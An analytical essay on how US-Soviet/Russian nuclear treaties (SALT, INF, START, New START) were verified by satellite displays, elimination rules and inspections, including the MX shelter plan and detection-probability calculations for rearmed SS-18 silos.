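A collection of American statements that opens with the US Department of State's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records one disagreement. It appears in a statement of 2 August 2000 and concerns SS-25 launchers at two Russian bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola. Russia was short of money and had not finished the garages in one restricted area at each base. It had declared nine launchers in each of these areas, but was temporarily keeping all eighteen in the bases' maintenance buildings.

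This mattered for displays because a request applied to launchers inside a restricted area. If American officials asked to see the unfinished restricted area, they might find no launchers there, while those in the maintenance building would stay under a roof. If they could ask only for the maintenance building, Russia could have shown nine launchers there and kept others in any garages already built in the restricted area.

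Russia proposed a solution in June 1999, which the United States accepted as a temporary measure. A display at the relevant part of the maintenance building would apply at the same time to every garage, finished or unfinished, in the matching restricted area. The same rule would cover inspections to count warheads. The United States planned to review progress on the garages after about two years. It warned that it would stop using the arrangement if Russia housed other launchers in this way or allowed less than the full procedures.

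The episode suggests that both governments still took displays seriously nearly six years after START entered into force, since they bothered to negotiate over eighteen launchers in the wrong buildings. But the statement does not mention any particular display, and the dispute was about where the launchers were parked, not about a refusal to show them.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, appears to have dropped displays on request. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* quotes the Obama administration's outline of the new system, which lists inspections, exhibitions, data exchanges, notifications and "provisions to facilitate the use of national technical means." The last item could cover several things, but the outline does not mention opening garages or moving bombers into the open on request.

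Dropping displays would fit the two governments' aims for the new treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, both hoped to make verification simpler, cheaper and less disruptive to military operations. A display requires a base to stop part of its normal work at twelve hours' notice so that the other side can take photographs for a few hours. By 2010, the two countries had fifteen years of experience with START inspections, which the administration said helped make simpler procedures possible.

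## Building and dismantling weapons so that they can be counted from above

A display on request lasts only a few hours. Treaties also governed how each side built, altered and scrapped its weapons, and the effects could stay visible for months or for an aircraft's whole life. Neither side had to request these measures, and satellites could photograph the results whenever the sky was clear.

### Telling similar bombers apart

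Analysts can't check a limit on one kind of bomber if it looks just like another kind. New START therefore required weapons in different categories to be "distinguishable", which it defined as differing in function and outward appearance in ways the other side could observe by national technical means or, where those were inconclusive, through its inspectors.

The B-1B bomber shows why the definition included inspectors. Under New START, the United States converted it to carry only conventional weapons by changing the fittings that hold the weapons. The aircraft looked much the same from above after the conversion.

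To convert a bomber under START, crews had to alter every weapons bay equipped for nuclear weapons so that it could no longer carry them, and remove or alter the joints that held such weapons outside the aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items Subject to the Treaty* (1996). They could not then fly the bomber and had to move it straight to a viewing site, where the other side had 20 days to inspect it before it changed category. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls the newer treaty's provisions "far less demanding" and says they left both countries freer to choose how to reduce their forces.

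SALT II did not provide for inspectors, so the differences between aircraft had to be clear from a distance. The 1979 treaty called them "functionally related observable differences," visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission, such as that of a heavy bomber. An aircraft whose bomb bay is permanently closed, for instance, cannot drop bombs from it.

The treaty applied this rule to 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft, known in the West as Bisons. They were in-flight refueling tankers, but they shared an airframe with a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union agreed to make them differ from the bomber in ways that showed they could not do its job, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never began.

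SALT II was more lenient towards bombers already in service, such as the American B-52. Those without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those with them, and the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. According to AirVectors, an enthusiast's aviation site, the United States added small extensions where the wing meets the body on B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, to make them recognisable. It equipped 98 B-52Gs with the missiles, beginning in 1982.

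Such an extension shows only which category the owner has put the aircraft in, but a B-52 without one might still be able to carry cruise missiles. A functional difference is better evidence because removing it would take substantial work. It also costs more, which is presumably why existing bombers got the easier rule.

The counting rules gave each owner a reason to make its weapons distinguishable. Under Article III of START, if one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them unless it was visibly different. Each of the first 150 such American bombers counted as ten warheads, while a bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one. Failing to make a bomber distinguishable could therefore use up nine extra warheads of the American allowance. For the Soviet Union, the difference was seven, because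 its cruise missile bombers counted as eight warheads each.

SALT II had a similar rule for missile launchers. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a missile carrying MIRVs, all its launchers of that type counted against the limit on such missiles. The treaty also named two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where every ICBM launcher counted against that limit, presumably because American analysts could not tell the silos apart. Launchers for missiles with MIRVs had to look different from other launchers on the outside if they were built or substantially changed later, but building programs already under way were exempt.

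### When a new weapon starts to count

A treaty also has to specify when a weapon under construction starts to count. Under START, this was mostly a moment that a satellite could photograph. A submarine's launch tubes started to count when the submarine first entered the water, and a bomber started to count when its airframe first came out of the assembly building.

A new silo counted once the excavation was finished and the concrete poured, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. Because of the time limit, a builder could not keep a silo out of the count by leaving it unfinished.

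Missiles themselves were harder to count from above. An ICBM was included in the total once it left the factory, but a satellite might see only a closed railcar or a canister.

### Destroying a silo

START required each side to destroy surplus silos in place. Crews first had to move all missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away. Elimination officially began when the crews opened, removed or destroyed the silo door, and their side had to notify the other.

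The crew then had to get rid of the door and destroy the top of the silo, either by digging to a depth of at least eight metres or with explosives to a depth of at least six. The protocol gives no reason for the different depths, but an explosion probably also damages the shaft below the crater. Until this was done, the silo counted as containing a missile, even if satellite images showed that it was empty.

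Afterwards, the crew could fill the rest of the shaft up to the bottom of the hole and smooth the sides for safety, but it could not yet fill the hole itself. The crew had 180 days from the start to finish the job, and the silo had to stay visible to satellites throughout the work and for 90 days afterwards. The site was therefore exposed for about nine months if the crew used all 180 days, and for at least three months even if it finished in a week.

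The observing side does not need to catch the demolition itself, because a large hole is good evidence that a silo has gone.

The protocol therefore relied on national technical means to verify the destruction of silos, but required inspectors for mobile ICBMs. The inspectors confirmed each missile's type, read its identifying number and watched crews crush, cut or blow up its parts. They also watched crews destroy mobile launchers by cutting up the mechanism that raises the missile and sawing at least 0.78 metres off the back of the truck. A silo's location identifies it, but a satellite might have had trouble telling which missile a crew was cutting up, or whether a shortened truck had been a launcher.

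A country that destroyed a silo could eliminate its missile or keep it as a non-deployed one, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an American commentary on the protocol. A satellite picture of the destroyed silo therefore confirmed that one launcher was gone, but the missile might be in storage.

### Destroying a bomber

Bombers went to special facilities to be scrapped. Crews could first remove the engines and other equipment, except what the other side needed to confirm the bomber's type.

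The process officially began when the crew cut off the tail section. The crew had to cut somewhere that was "obviously not an assembly joint," because an aircraft cut at a joint would be easier to put back together. Once the tail was off, the bomber stopped counting under the treaty. The crew then removed the wings by any method and cut the remaining fuselage in two where the wings had been attached, again away from a joint.

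The owner had to do all this within 60 days, in view of satellites, and then leave the pieces at the site for 90 days. If the other side sent inspectors to confirm that the work was complete, the owner could clear the pieces as soon as the inspectors had finished.

The procedure did not fit every aircraft. *START I*, an article-by-article legal analysis of the treaty, notes that there was no agreed way to eliminate a heavy bomber that had no tail section. The American B-2, a flying wing, has no tail. Neither side could eliminate such an aircraft until the treaty's commission agreed on a method.

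A submarine's owner had to bring it to a designated facility and open or remove all its launch-tube hatches. The owner could then remove the section of the hull that held the missiles, or just the tubes and the parts of the hull around them. If it chose the second method, it had to cut the tubes in two and leave them in the open nearby. It could put the submarine back into service without missiles, but the rebuilt vessel had to look different from a missile submarine.

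| Item destroyed under START | Time allowed | How long the result stayed visible afterwards | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | 180 days | 90 days | None required |
| Submarine launch tubes, with the whole missile section removed | 270 days | No further period | None required |
| Submarine launch tubes, removed with the surrounding hull | 180 days | At least 10 days after notice of completion | None required |
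| Heavy bomber | 60 days | 90 days, or until an inspection confirmed completion | Optional |
| Garage for mobile launchers | No limit stated | 90 days, or until an inspection | Optional |
| Mobile launcher | No limit stated | No period required | Inspectors watched |

For bombers and garages, a visit could replace up to 90 days of exposure. But the owner could not insist on a visit, and had to leave the remains in place if nobody came.

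### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

Silos were easy to count because they were large and never moved, which also made them easy to hit. By the late 1970s, Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American silos. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) reported that the Soviet Union was expected to be able to destroy more than 90 percent of American land-based missiles by the early to mid-1980s.

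The Air Force was developing a new missile, the MX, which was 71 feet long and carried ten warheads. Under the Carter administration's plan, crews would secretly move the missiles between shelters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) gives the standard version as 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, or 23 shelters per missile. A Soviet planner who did not know which shelters were occupied would have to attack all of them to be sure of destroying every missile.

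But SALT II limited the number of such missiles and required each side to let the other check that number by national technical means. So the Soviet Union had to be able to count the American missiles without learning where each one was.

The plan tried to achieve this by letting satellites watch the missiles when secrecy did not matter. Under controlled assembly, crews would put each missile together at a designated site in view of satellites, then take it to its group of shelters. Soviet analysts could keep a running total of the missiles that went in. Crews would begin to shuffle each missile among the shelters only after that.

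A count at the entrance would miss any missile that came in another way, so the plan also provided for opening the shelters. Crews would uncover openings in the roofs so that satellites could photograph the interior. If they opened all 23 shelters in a group at once, Soviet analysts could confirm that the group held only one missile. The analysts would also see where it was, so crews would then have to close the roofs and move the missile in secret. After that, the Soviet Union would have only a 1 in 23 chance of guessing which shelter held it.

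Concern about counting also affected the shelters' design. Soule and Davison found that vertical shelters, similar to silos, were the cheapest, but critics doubted that anyone could monitor how many missiles they held. By mid-1979, the administration was concentrating on a horizontal design in which missiles would travel on rails through trenches with removable roofs.

### What hiding the missiles would cost

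Soule and Davison estimated that a larger system, with 310 missiles and 5,500 vertical shelters, would cost about $35 billion in 1980 dollars, including 12.5 years of operation. The aim was for 1,000 American warheads to survive an attack by 5,928 Soviet ones. Those 1,000 warheads are the load of 100 missiles, just under a third of the force.

The cost depended heavily on the number of Soviet warheads. If the Soviet Union stayed within the SALT II limits but put as many warheads as it could on its missiles, it could have 8,200, and the cost of keeping 1,000 American warheads safe would rise to $41 billion. The cost would be $63 billion if the Soviet Union abandoned the limits and built up to 23,000 warheads, and $27 billion if a future treaty held it to 3,900.

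The United States therefore had its own reasons to want Soviet missiles to be countable. SALT II did not limit missiles in storage, because they were too hard to monitor. Soule and Davison made a rare estimate of what it can cost to be unable to count the other side's weapons. They calculated that the United States could protect itself against 4,500 extra Soviet warheads by building another 5,500 shelters, for as much as $14 billion.

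The Office of Technology Assessment thought 4,600 shelters would be too few if the Soviet Union kept adding warheads. If recent trends continued, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Construction would take so long that officials would have to decide how many shelters to build before they knew what the Soviet Union was building.

### Objections to the shelters

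*Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, reviews how existing treaties and future negotiations would affect each way of basing the MX. One risk it discusses is that the Soviet Union might build a similar shelter system. New silos take a long time to build, and satellites can see the work, but a shelter system would already have thousands of empty shelters and the roads, crews and communications needed to support more missiles. A Soviet system the size of the American one would have 4,400 empty shelters, so if the Soviet Union had enough ten-warhead missiles in storage, it could in principle add 44,000 warheads without building another shelter.

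It could do this openly, by leaving the treaty and filling the shelters quickly, or it could try to add missiles secretly. The study warned that the United States might be unable to verify the violation adequately once the secret missiles were in place.

The study partly answered this by pointing out that the risk of detection makes secret deployment hard to justify unless a country can add enough missiles to affect the strategic balance. A handful of extra missiles would hardly have mattered in 1981. But the study added that the number needed to affect the balance falls quickly as treaties reduce the permitted forces, so a shelter system would become more worrying as disarmament succeeded.

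The study proposed more cooperative measures to solve the counting problem, but these raised difficulties of their own. American negotiators would have to design each procedure with a future Soviet missile in mind as well as the MX. They would also have to ask for some procedures they didn't need, so they could give them up in bargaining. The study predicted that they would have to discuss how each side deployed and operated its missiles in more detail than any earlier agreement had required.

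The two governments also disagreed about whether the shelters counted as launchers. SALT II banned new fixed ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union said the ban covered the shelters. The United States replied that a shelter could not launch anything by itself. It said the launching equipment, including power supplies and communications, would travel with the missile, so only occupied shelters would contain a launcher.

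The definition mattered because SALT II allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, and 4,600 shelters would also have broken that limit under the Soviet definition. That definition would have been much easier to verify, since satellites can count shelters. The American definition better reflected how many missiles the United States could fire at once, but checking it depended on the cooperative measures.

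Even if both sides followed the rules, the system could encourage them to build more. Soviet planners would have a reason to add warheads until they could cover all the shelters, and American planners would have to keep adding shelters to stay ahead. The study noted that an antimissile defense could effectively double the number of shelters by forcing the Soviet Union to aim two warheads at each. The United States would have had to amend or leave the ABM Treaty to build such a defense.

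The plan also depended on the Soviet Union being unable to tell a full shelter from an empty one. If Soviet intelligence had found a reliable sign of which shelters were occupied, the 4,400 empty shelters would have offered little protection. The Office of Technology Assessment described this kind of concealment as practically a new technology and thought some doubt might remain even after successful tests. It did not think any of the alternative shelter layouts it examined would reduce the risk.

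### Counting the total without finding each missile

Judging by the MX plan, a country can reveal how many weapons it has without revealing where each one is. It has to let the other side count them as they enter a closed area, show from time to time that no others have entered, and move the weapons afterwards. It also has to put up thousands of extra buildings and keep the weapons' locations secret for years. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that construction could leave thousands of square miles of rangeland unproductive.

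Missile submarines come close to this without shelters, because analysts can count them in port before they hide at sea. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore expected few new verification problems if the United States put the MX missile on small submarines.

The same study considered giving surface missile ships visible markings so that satellites could count them, but the markings would also help the Soviet navy find and follow the ships. Keeping the ships within set areas would make counting easier, but the Soviet Union could then concentrate its search there. SALT II banned missile ships because the negotiators could find no way to make them countable without leaving them too exposed. It is hardest to make objects countable without exposing them when an observer has to find each one to count it, as would also be true of data centers.

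The Reagan administration dropped the shelter plan in October 1981, before any shelters were in service. The United States later renamed the MX the Peacekeeper and put it in existing Minuteman silos. The shelter plan was therefore supported only by calculations, and nobody found out whether Soviet analysts would have trusted the count or whether American crews could have kept the missiles' locations secret.

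## What a view from above can prove

How much a satellite can prove depends largely on how long an activity stays visible. When a crew destroys a silo, the hole stays open for at least three months, so a satellite can miss it many times and still find it. A crew putting warheads back on a missile has to open the silo door and bring up special vehicles, but within a day the door is shut and the vehicles are gone.

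Edenburn and Trost (2000) calculated the odds for one such case in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

### 154 missiles without warheads

The case came from START II, a treaty that was signed in 1993 but never entered into force. It would have required Russia to eliminate its SS-18s, large silo-based missiles with ten warheads each. In 1997 the American and Russian presidents agreed that by the end of 2003 each side would deactivate the missiles it had to eliminate, for example by removing their warheads. The missiles could stay until the end of 2007, so for four years Russia could have secretly put the warheads back. The 154 SS-18s could have carried 1,540 warheads, nearly half of the 3,000 to 3,500 that START II would have allowed each country.

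Edenburn and Trost assumed that Russian crews would need 12 hours to rearm a missile and could rearm eight a day, so rearming the whole force would take about 19 days. They then compared two ways of detecting the rearming.

A confirming check shows whether a violation has already happened. Inspectors who open a silo can find warheads on the missile whether a crew put them there yesterday or last year. A catch-in-the-act check works only while the violation is under way. A satellite may photograph an open silo door or loading equipment beside it, but a photograph of a closed door shows only that nobody is loading the missile at that moment.

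START allowed ten warhead inspections a year, and START II would have kept that number. For each one, a crew removed the front section of a missile, took it to a nearby building and covered the warheads with a blanket, and the inspectors counted the bumps. Each inspection took about 12 hours, as part of a ten-day trip.

Edenburn and Trost found that ten inspections a year would have slightly less than a 25 percent chance of discovering the rearming before all 154 missiles were ready. They also set a stricter standard, a 90 percent chance of discovery before crews had rearmed 30 missiles, about a fifth of the force. Meeting it would take roughly 2,000 inspections a year, costing about $20 million, or roughly 9,000 satellite views of silos at random times, costing about $46 million. The $46 million may be an error, since 9,000 views at the study's price of about $4,000 each would cost $36 million.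 Satellites would cost more than inspections at either figure.

### The odds of photographing an open silo

If satellites take 9,000 photographs a year, each of one silo chosen at random from 154, they photograph each silo about once every six days. A job that takes 12 hours therefore has about an 8 percent chance of being photographed, and 30 such jobs would appear in an average of 2.4 photographs. Because the photographs come at random, the chance that none shows work in progress is about exp(−2.4), or 0.09, so the chance that at least one does is 0.91.

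More generally, suppose satellites take *n* views a year of *N* silos, crews rearm *k* missiles, and each job stays visible for *w* hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

odds of discovery ≈ 1 − exp(−n × k × w / (N × 8,760))

With the study's numbers:

1 − exp(−9,000 × 30 × 12 / (154 × 8,760)) = 0.91

Appendix B of the study calculates this slightly differently. At eight missiles a day and half a day each, crews are working on four silos at any moment, so a random view has a 4 in 154 chance of catching one. Rearming 30 missiles takes 3.75 days, and satellites take about 92 views in that time:

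1 − (1 − 4/154)^92 = 0.91

The two methods also give nearly the same results at other rates of photography. With 5,000 views a year, the chance of discovery reaches 90 percent by the time crews have rearmed 51 missiles according to Appendix B, or 52 according to the approximation. With 10,000 views, the figures are 25 and 26.

The number of missiles rearmed per day does not appear in the formula because faster work means more open silos at once but fewer days to photograph them, and these effects cancel out. The formula also applies to other sites, including data centers, if a violation is visible for a limited time and the observer looks at random.

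### The odds of finding a rearmed missile

An inspector can find a missile that a crew is rearming and also one that it finished earlier. By the time the crews have rearmed 30 missiles, the first has been ready for more than three days and the last has only just been finished. On average, each has been ready for about half the time the crews have been at work. If they rearm *r* missiles a day, this is *k*/2*r* days, or 12*k*/*r* hours. The formula becomes:

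odds of discovery ≈ 1 − exp(−n × k × (w + 12k/r) / (N × 8,760))

For 30 missiles at eight a day, an inspector has an average of 57 hours to find each violation, compared with 12 hours for a satellite. With 2,000 inspections a year, the odds are 0.92.

For ten inspections a year and the whole force of 154 missiles, the formula gives 0.24, in line with the study's "a little less than 25%." The crews need 19 days and inspections are on average 36 days apart, so the chance of an inspection during those 19 days is roughly even. If one takes place, on average about half the missiles are still unarmed, and the inspectors may pick one of those.

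Appendix A combines the chance of discovery at each inspection in turn. The chance that an inspector picks a rearmed missile is the number rearmed so far divided by 154. The appendix adds the 4 in 154 chance of finding a crew at work and subtracts the overlap. With 2,000 inspections a year, the chance of discovery reaches 90 percent by the 29th missile, or by the 28th using the approximation.

The table shows how many missiles crews could rearm before the odds of discovery reached 90 percent, according to Edenburn and Trost.

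| Checks per year | Inspections, one missile rearmed a day | Inspections, eight a day | Inspections, 64 a day | Satellite views, any speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 42 | 110 | Not reached |
| 2,000 | 11 | 29 | 69 | 129 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 17 | 36 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 25 |

If the crews work very fast, inspections are not much better than photographs at catching them early, because finished missiles have little time to accumulate. But once the crews have rearmed the whole force, the next inspection is practically certain to discover what satellite photographs of the closed doors would never reveal. With ten inspections a year, the wait for that inspection would be about five weeks on average.

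### Fast and slow cheating

A Russian government that wanted to rearm missiles without being caught by inspectors would therefore have had to do it quickly. If crews rearmed one missile a week, ten inspections a year would have about a 43 percent chance of detecting this before they had rearmed 30. If they rearmed eight a day, the chance would be only about 1 percent.

Working slowly would protect a cheat from satellites more than the formula suggests. Edenburn and Trost count any photograph of an open door or loading equipment as a discovery, but crews also open silos for maintenance. Suppose each silo needs two 12-hour maintenance jobs a year. Then 9,000 views would include about 25 photographs of innocent work, or one every two weeks. Two or three photographs of open silos within four days would look odd, but the same number over seven months probably would not, even though the formula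 gives the same odds of discovery in both cases.

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose checking nuclear limits by satellite after New START. They accept that a country could pass off loading as maintenance, but expect an abnormal rate of such work to reveal the violation. That seems right for a large, hurried violation, but even a few confirming checks a year would be valuable against a slow one.

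Edenburn and Trost also considered combining 9,000 satellite views with ten inspections a year. The satellites would probably detect rearming early, and if they missed it, the inspectors would find it soon after the crews had finished. The combination would have cost more than $40 million a year.

These odds apply to one kind of cheating at silos whose locations both sides know. The Office of Technology Assessment thought analysts could calculate the odds for random samples of declared missiles, but not for a whole verification system. It also noted that the risk of getting caught may deter a government from cheating even when discovery is not nearly certain.

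### Assumptions that have aged

The price of satellite images is the most obviously dated assumption. Edenburn and Trost used a 1998 estimate of $3,700 for a commercial image of an 11-kilometre square. They assumed that an average image would show 1.5 silos, since silos were about 6 kilometres apart. Processing and management brought the cost to about $4,000 per silo view.

At that price, satellites were a poor way to reach 90 percent. Aircraft could have provided 9,000 views for about $3 million a year. To match that, each satellite view would have had to cost about $330, a twelfth of the study's price.

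Another option was to put sensors on the silo doors. A sensor records whether anyone has opened the door, so an inspector can make a confirming check later by reading it, without looking at the missile. About 2,000 random readings a year would have cost roughly $4.5 million, and sensors that reported by satellite would have cost $3.6 million. But the host country could have tampered with the sensors between visits, or caused so many false alarms that people stopped trusting them.

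The number of satellites has changed too. A country can predict when a satellite will pass and schedule forbidden work for the gaps. Edenburn and Trost said a satellite had to be able to see each silo at least every 12 hours to prevent this. The dedicated satellite they considered would return only every 20 hours, so they thought two would be needed, at around $500 million each. They also mentioned a planned American group of at least 24 radar satellites that could have passed over the missile fields every hour, but it was never launched.

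There are now far more satellites. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone provide images sharp and frequent enough to detect missile loading. Photographing every silo every 12 hours would take about 112,000 views a year. If the images were evenly spaced and clear, they would always capture a 12-hour job, and the odds in the formula would no longer matter.

The study's satellite figures also make no allowance for cloud. Its weather data show overcast skies up to 60 percent of the time in winter near the SS-18 fields. If cloud blocked 60 percent of the 9,000 views at random, the chance of discovery would fall from 91 to about 62 percent. The effect could be worse, because one spell of bad weather might cover most of the four days needed to rearm 30 missiles. Radar satellites largely solve this problem, since they can detect large vehicles and cranes through cloud.

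The study's figure of 12 hours to replace a missile's warheads was only a rough estimate. (Morić and Korda instead describe it as the time needed to load the missile itself.) If a crew could replace the warheads in six hours, the odds with 9,000 random views would drop to 70 percent.

Better satellites make it much more likely that somebody will photograph a violation in progress. But if nobody does, a later photograph of the closed door is no better evidence than it would have been in 2000.

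### What changes when the roof opens

An undeclared launcher in a closed garage presents the same problem as a rearmed missile in a silo. Suppose the launcher takes an hour to drive in and then stays for a year. A satellite that passes every 12 hours has about a 1 in 12 chance of photographing the arrival. For the rest of the year, its photographs will show only a closed roof.

A display turns this into a confirming check. With the garage roofs open, an analyst can count the launchers at the base regardless of when they arrived. A year's seven START requests would have had at most a 70 percent chance of covering the garage with the extra launcher, assuming the launcher stayed there.

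Because launchers on the road did not have to be displayed, an owner could also hide an extra launcher by sending a legal one away. Morić and Korda suggest painting large codes on launchers so that a satellite can identify each one. An extra launcher would then need either a new code, which would not match the declared list, or a copy of another launcher's code, which might appear in two places at once. They also propose a weaker version in which each base has its own marking, and crews could cover or remove it when a launcher goes on patrol.

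Opening a silo door is less informative, partly because today's commercial images may not be sharp enough. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of a submarine's open launch tubes, with details as small as about 30 centimetres, in which five bumps could be missile canisters or protective water seals. American military satellites can take sharper pictures. In 2019 Donald Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts concluded that it showed details of 10 centimetres or less. Morić and Korda think that would be enough to tell a loaded silo from an empty one in good conditions, though a dummy missile might pass for a real one. They suggest lighting the inside of the silo, painting the missile's nose cover in a distinctive colour, or putting radar reflectors in empty silos.

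None of this would have settled the SS-18 case. The missiles were going to stay in their silos without warheads, so an open door would have revealed a missile whether or not Russia was cheating. Edenburn and Trost thought cameras on a low-flying aircraft could confirm that the warheads were missing, but only if crews had also removed the nose cover. They did not assess satellites for this task because they could not say whether the images would be good enough to count warheads or detect deception.

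Morić and Korda propose having a crew remove a missile's nose cover while a satellite passes over, so that analysts can count the objects underneath. The count would be an upper limit on the missile's warheads, because the satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy. A country that wanted to cheat would gain little by making its decoys look like extra warheads. Afterward, the crew would have to put the cover back, and the count would be reliable only until someone opened the missile again.

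### Notice time and hiding time

A display confirms that a base has no extra launcher only if the owner cannot move one away after receiving the request. If the notice period is 12 hours and the crew can hide a launcher in two, any extra launcher will be gone before the roofs open. A satellite can then reveal the violation only by photographing the launcher during its two-hour drive. With one pass every 12 hours at a random time, the chance of that is about one in six, and it is lower if the crew knows when the satellite is due.

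The notice period therefore has to be shorter than the time needed to hide the violation. This is possible for warheads. If taking the warheads off an SS-18 takes as long as putting them on, a crew could not finish with one hour's notice but might with 12. The crew would need to disarm only one missile, because the inspectors would look only in the silo they had chosen. Edenburn and Trost assumed that inspectors would give too little warning for this, and acknowledged that such short notice would depart significantly from START's procedures.

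The condition is much harder to meet for mobile launchers. The largest restricted area that START allowed would be about 2.2 kilometres across if it were square, so a launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour could cross it in seven minutes, though it would still need somewhere to hide. New START gave Russia one hour to lock down a base after an inspection was announced. According to Morić and Korda, American inspectors observed that this was often long enough for Russia to move its mobile launchers out. START gave an owner far more time, up to 12 hours, before the roofs had to be opened for display.

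Very short notice would be difficult for the base, since its crews need time to open roofs and move launchers safely. A treaty could instead forbid any launcher from leaving once the request arrives, even if the display begins hours later. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for inspecting satellites in orbit. An inspecting spacecraft may need many days to reach a satellite, so the satellite would have to hold its orbit during that time.

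But someone has to check that everything stays in place. In some START inspections, inspectors could patrol the edge of the site, stand at its exits and examine departing vehicles, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). If only satellites watch a display, there are no inspectors at the exits, and a launcher could leave between passes.

Some of Morić and Korda's ideas for warhead stores could help with this. They suggest putting concrete blocks in front of bunker doors, so that anyone who wants to remove a warhead first has to bring heavy equipment, which takes time and is easy to see. They also suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. A vehicle would disturb the sand or move the chains, and a radar satellite could detect the change by comparing images from before and after, so it would not need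 to pass over while the vehicle was moving. At a missile base, though, legal traffic would cause the same changes, so the method would work best if the treaty stopped all traffic from the request until the display began.

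## Whether displays replaced inspections in nuclear treaties

The American and Soviet treaties with displays had more inspections than those without, which suggests that displays did not replace inspections. SALT I and SALT II had neither inspections nor displays on request. The INF Treaty and START introduced both, and New START later reduced the number of inspections and apparently dropped displays as well.

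| | How warheads counted | Displays on request | On-site inspections | Inspectors stationed at missile plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | No limit on warheads | No | No | No |
| SALT II (1979) | No overall limit, but a limit on launchers for missiles with MIRVs | No | No | No |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Missiles banned outright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| START (1991) | A fixed number for each type of missile | Yes | Nine kinds, including 28 short-notice visits a year | Yes |
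| New START (2010) | The actual number on each missile | Apparently not | 18 short-notice visits a year | No |

The Congressional Research Service writes that New START required the parties to display their forces, but it mentions this in the same sentence as exhibitions, at which one side shows a weapon to the other's visitors, and it describes no right to request a display.

Displays may have replaced some inspections even though the two arrived together, because negotiators might have demanded even more visits without displays. Testing this requires comparing what inspectors checked with what a display could show.

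### SALT without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II until 1986, even though it was never ratified, according to Morić and Korda. They checked each other with satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. This is the best historical evidence that two rivals can carry out an arms treaty without inspectors. Morić and Korda also mention short-notice inspections under the SALT agreements, apparently by mistake.

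The nuclear treaties of the 1970s could be verified without inspections largely because the negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. Even Schneider (2026), a stern critic of arms control, writes that these treaties took the limits of remote monitoring into account. The claim appears in *The INF Treaty and New START*, a collection of his articles from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank.

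In 1985 Ronald Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had violated both SALT agreements. American officials reached these findings without visiting Soviet bases, so remote monitoring could at least give grounds for an accusation, though it could not show how many violations they had missed. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique from the Heritage Foundation, calls SALT II's verification provisions ineffective.

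### START's nine inspections

Article XI of START lists nine kinds of inspection. The table compares each with what satellites could have established with the help of a display or wreckage left in the open.

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | Could satellites have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Whether the first declared numbers and types at a site were right | Partly |
| Data update | Whether later declarations were right | Partly |
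| New facility | Whether declarations for a newly listed site were right | Partly |
| Reentry vehicle | Whether a missile carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to it | No |
| Suspect-site | Whether a plant was secretly assembling mobile missiles | No |
| Post-exercise dispersal | Whether a base had too many mobile launchers after an exercise | Mostly |
| Conversion or elimination | Whether crews had altered or destroyed weapons as required | For silos, but not for mobile missiles |
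| Close-out | Whether a site leaving the treaty's list had really shut down | Partly |
| Formerly declared facility | Whether a site no longer on the list was back in forbidden use | Only for work outdoors |

Displays came closest to replacing the inspections that checked declared data, but inspectors could also look inside storage buildings and read each mobile missile's serial number. A satellite might confirm that a base had nine launchers without revealing that one of the missiles was supposed to be somewhere else.

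START's displays could not show satellites how many warheads a missile carried, because the missiles stayed closed. They could not reveal secret assembly either, because it happened indoors and no display rule applied to factories. Under START, inspectors also stayed permanently at plants that assembled mobile missiles to count each missile as it left. A satellite could have done this only if it had been overhead every time a missile passed through the gate.

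In START's rules for exercises, the negotiators chose an extra display for bombers but inspections for mobile missiles. The treaty text doesn't explain the difference, but bombers are easy to recognise from above, unlike a missile in a canister. The inspectors also had to account for launchers that had not yet returned.

The clearest case of a display replacing an inspection comes from the INF Treaty, at the SS-25 bases that American inspectors had no right to visit. Even in this case, the United States also needed its inspectors at Votkinsk.

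### What replaced the inspections New START dropped

New START's cut from 28 short-notice inspections to 18 was smaller than it looks. Each side could make ten "Type One" visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" visits to places such as storage sites and repair shops. On a Type One visit, inspectors could both check the declared data and count the warheads on one missile, which had taken two separate inspections under START. So the number of checks was the same:

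10 × 2 + 8 = 28

The bigger loss was the permanent monitoring of missile plants. Each side instead had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also had to list the serial numbers of its mobile missiles and update a shared database whenever a missile moved between sites. Visiting inspectors could then check the missiles' numbers against the database.

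Notices and database entries therefore replaced the inspectors at the gate, and other inspectors checked these records later. Satellites could help by observing the plant after a notice arrived. But if Russia never announced a missile, no notice would prompt a satellite observation, and inspectors would have no database entry to check.

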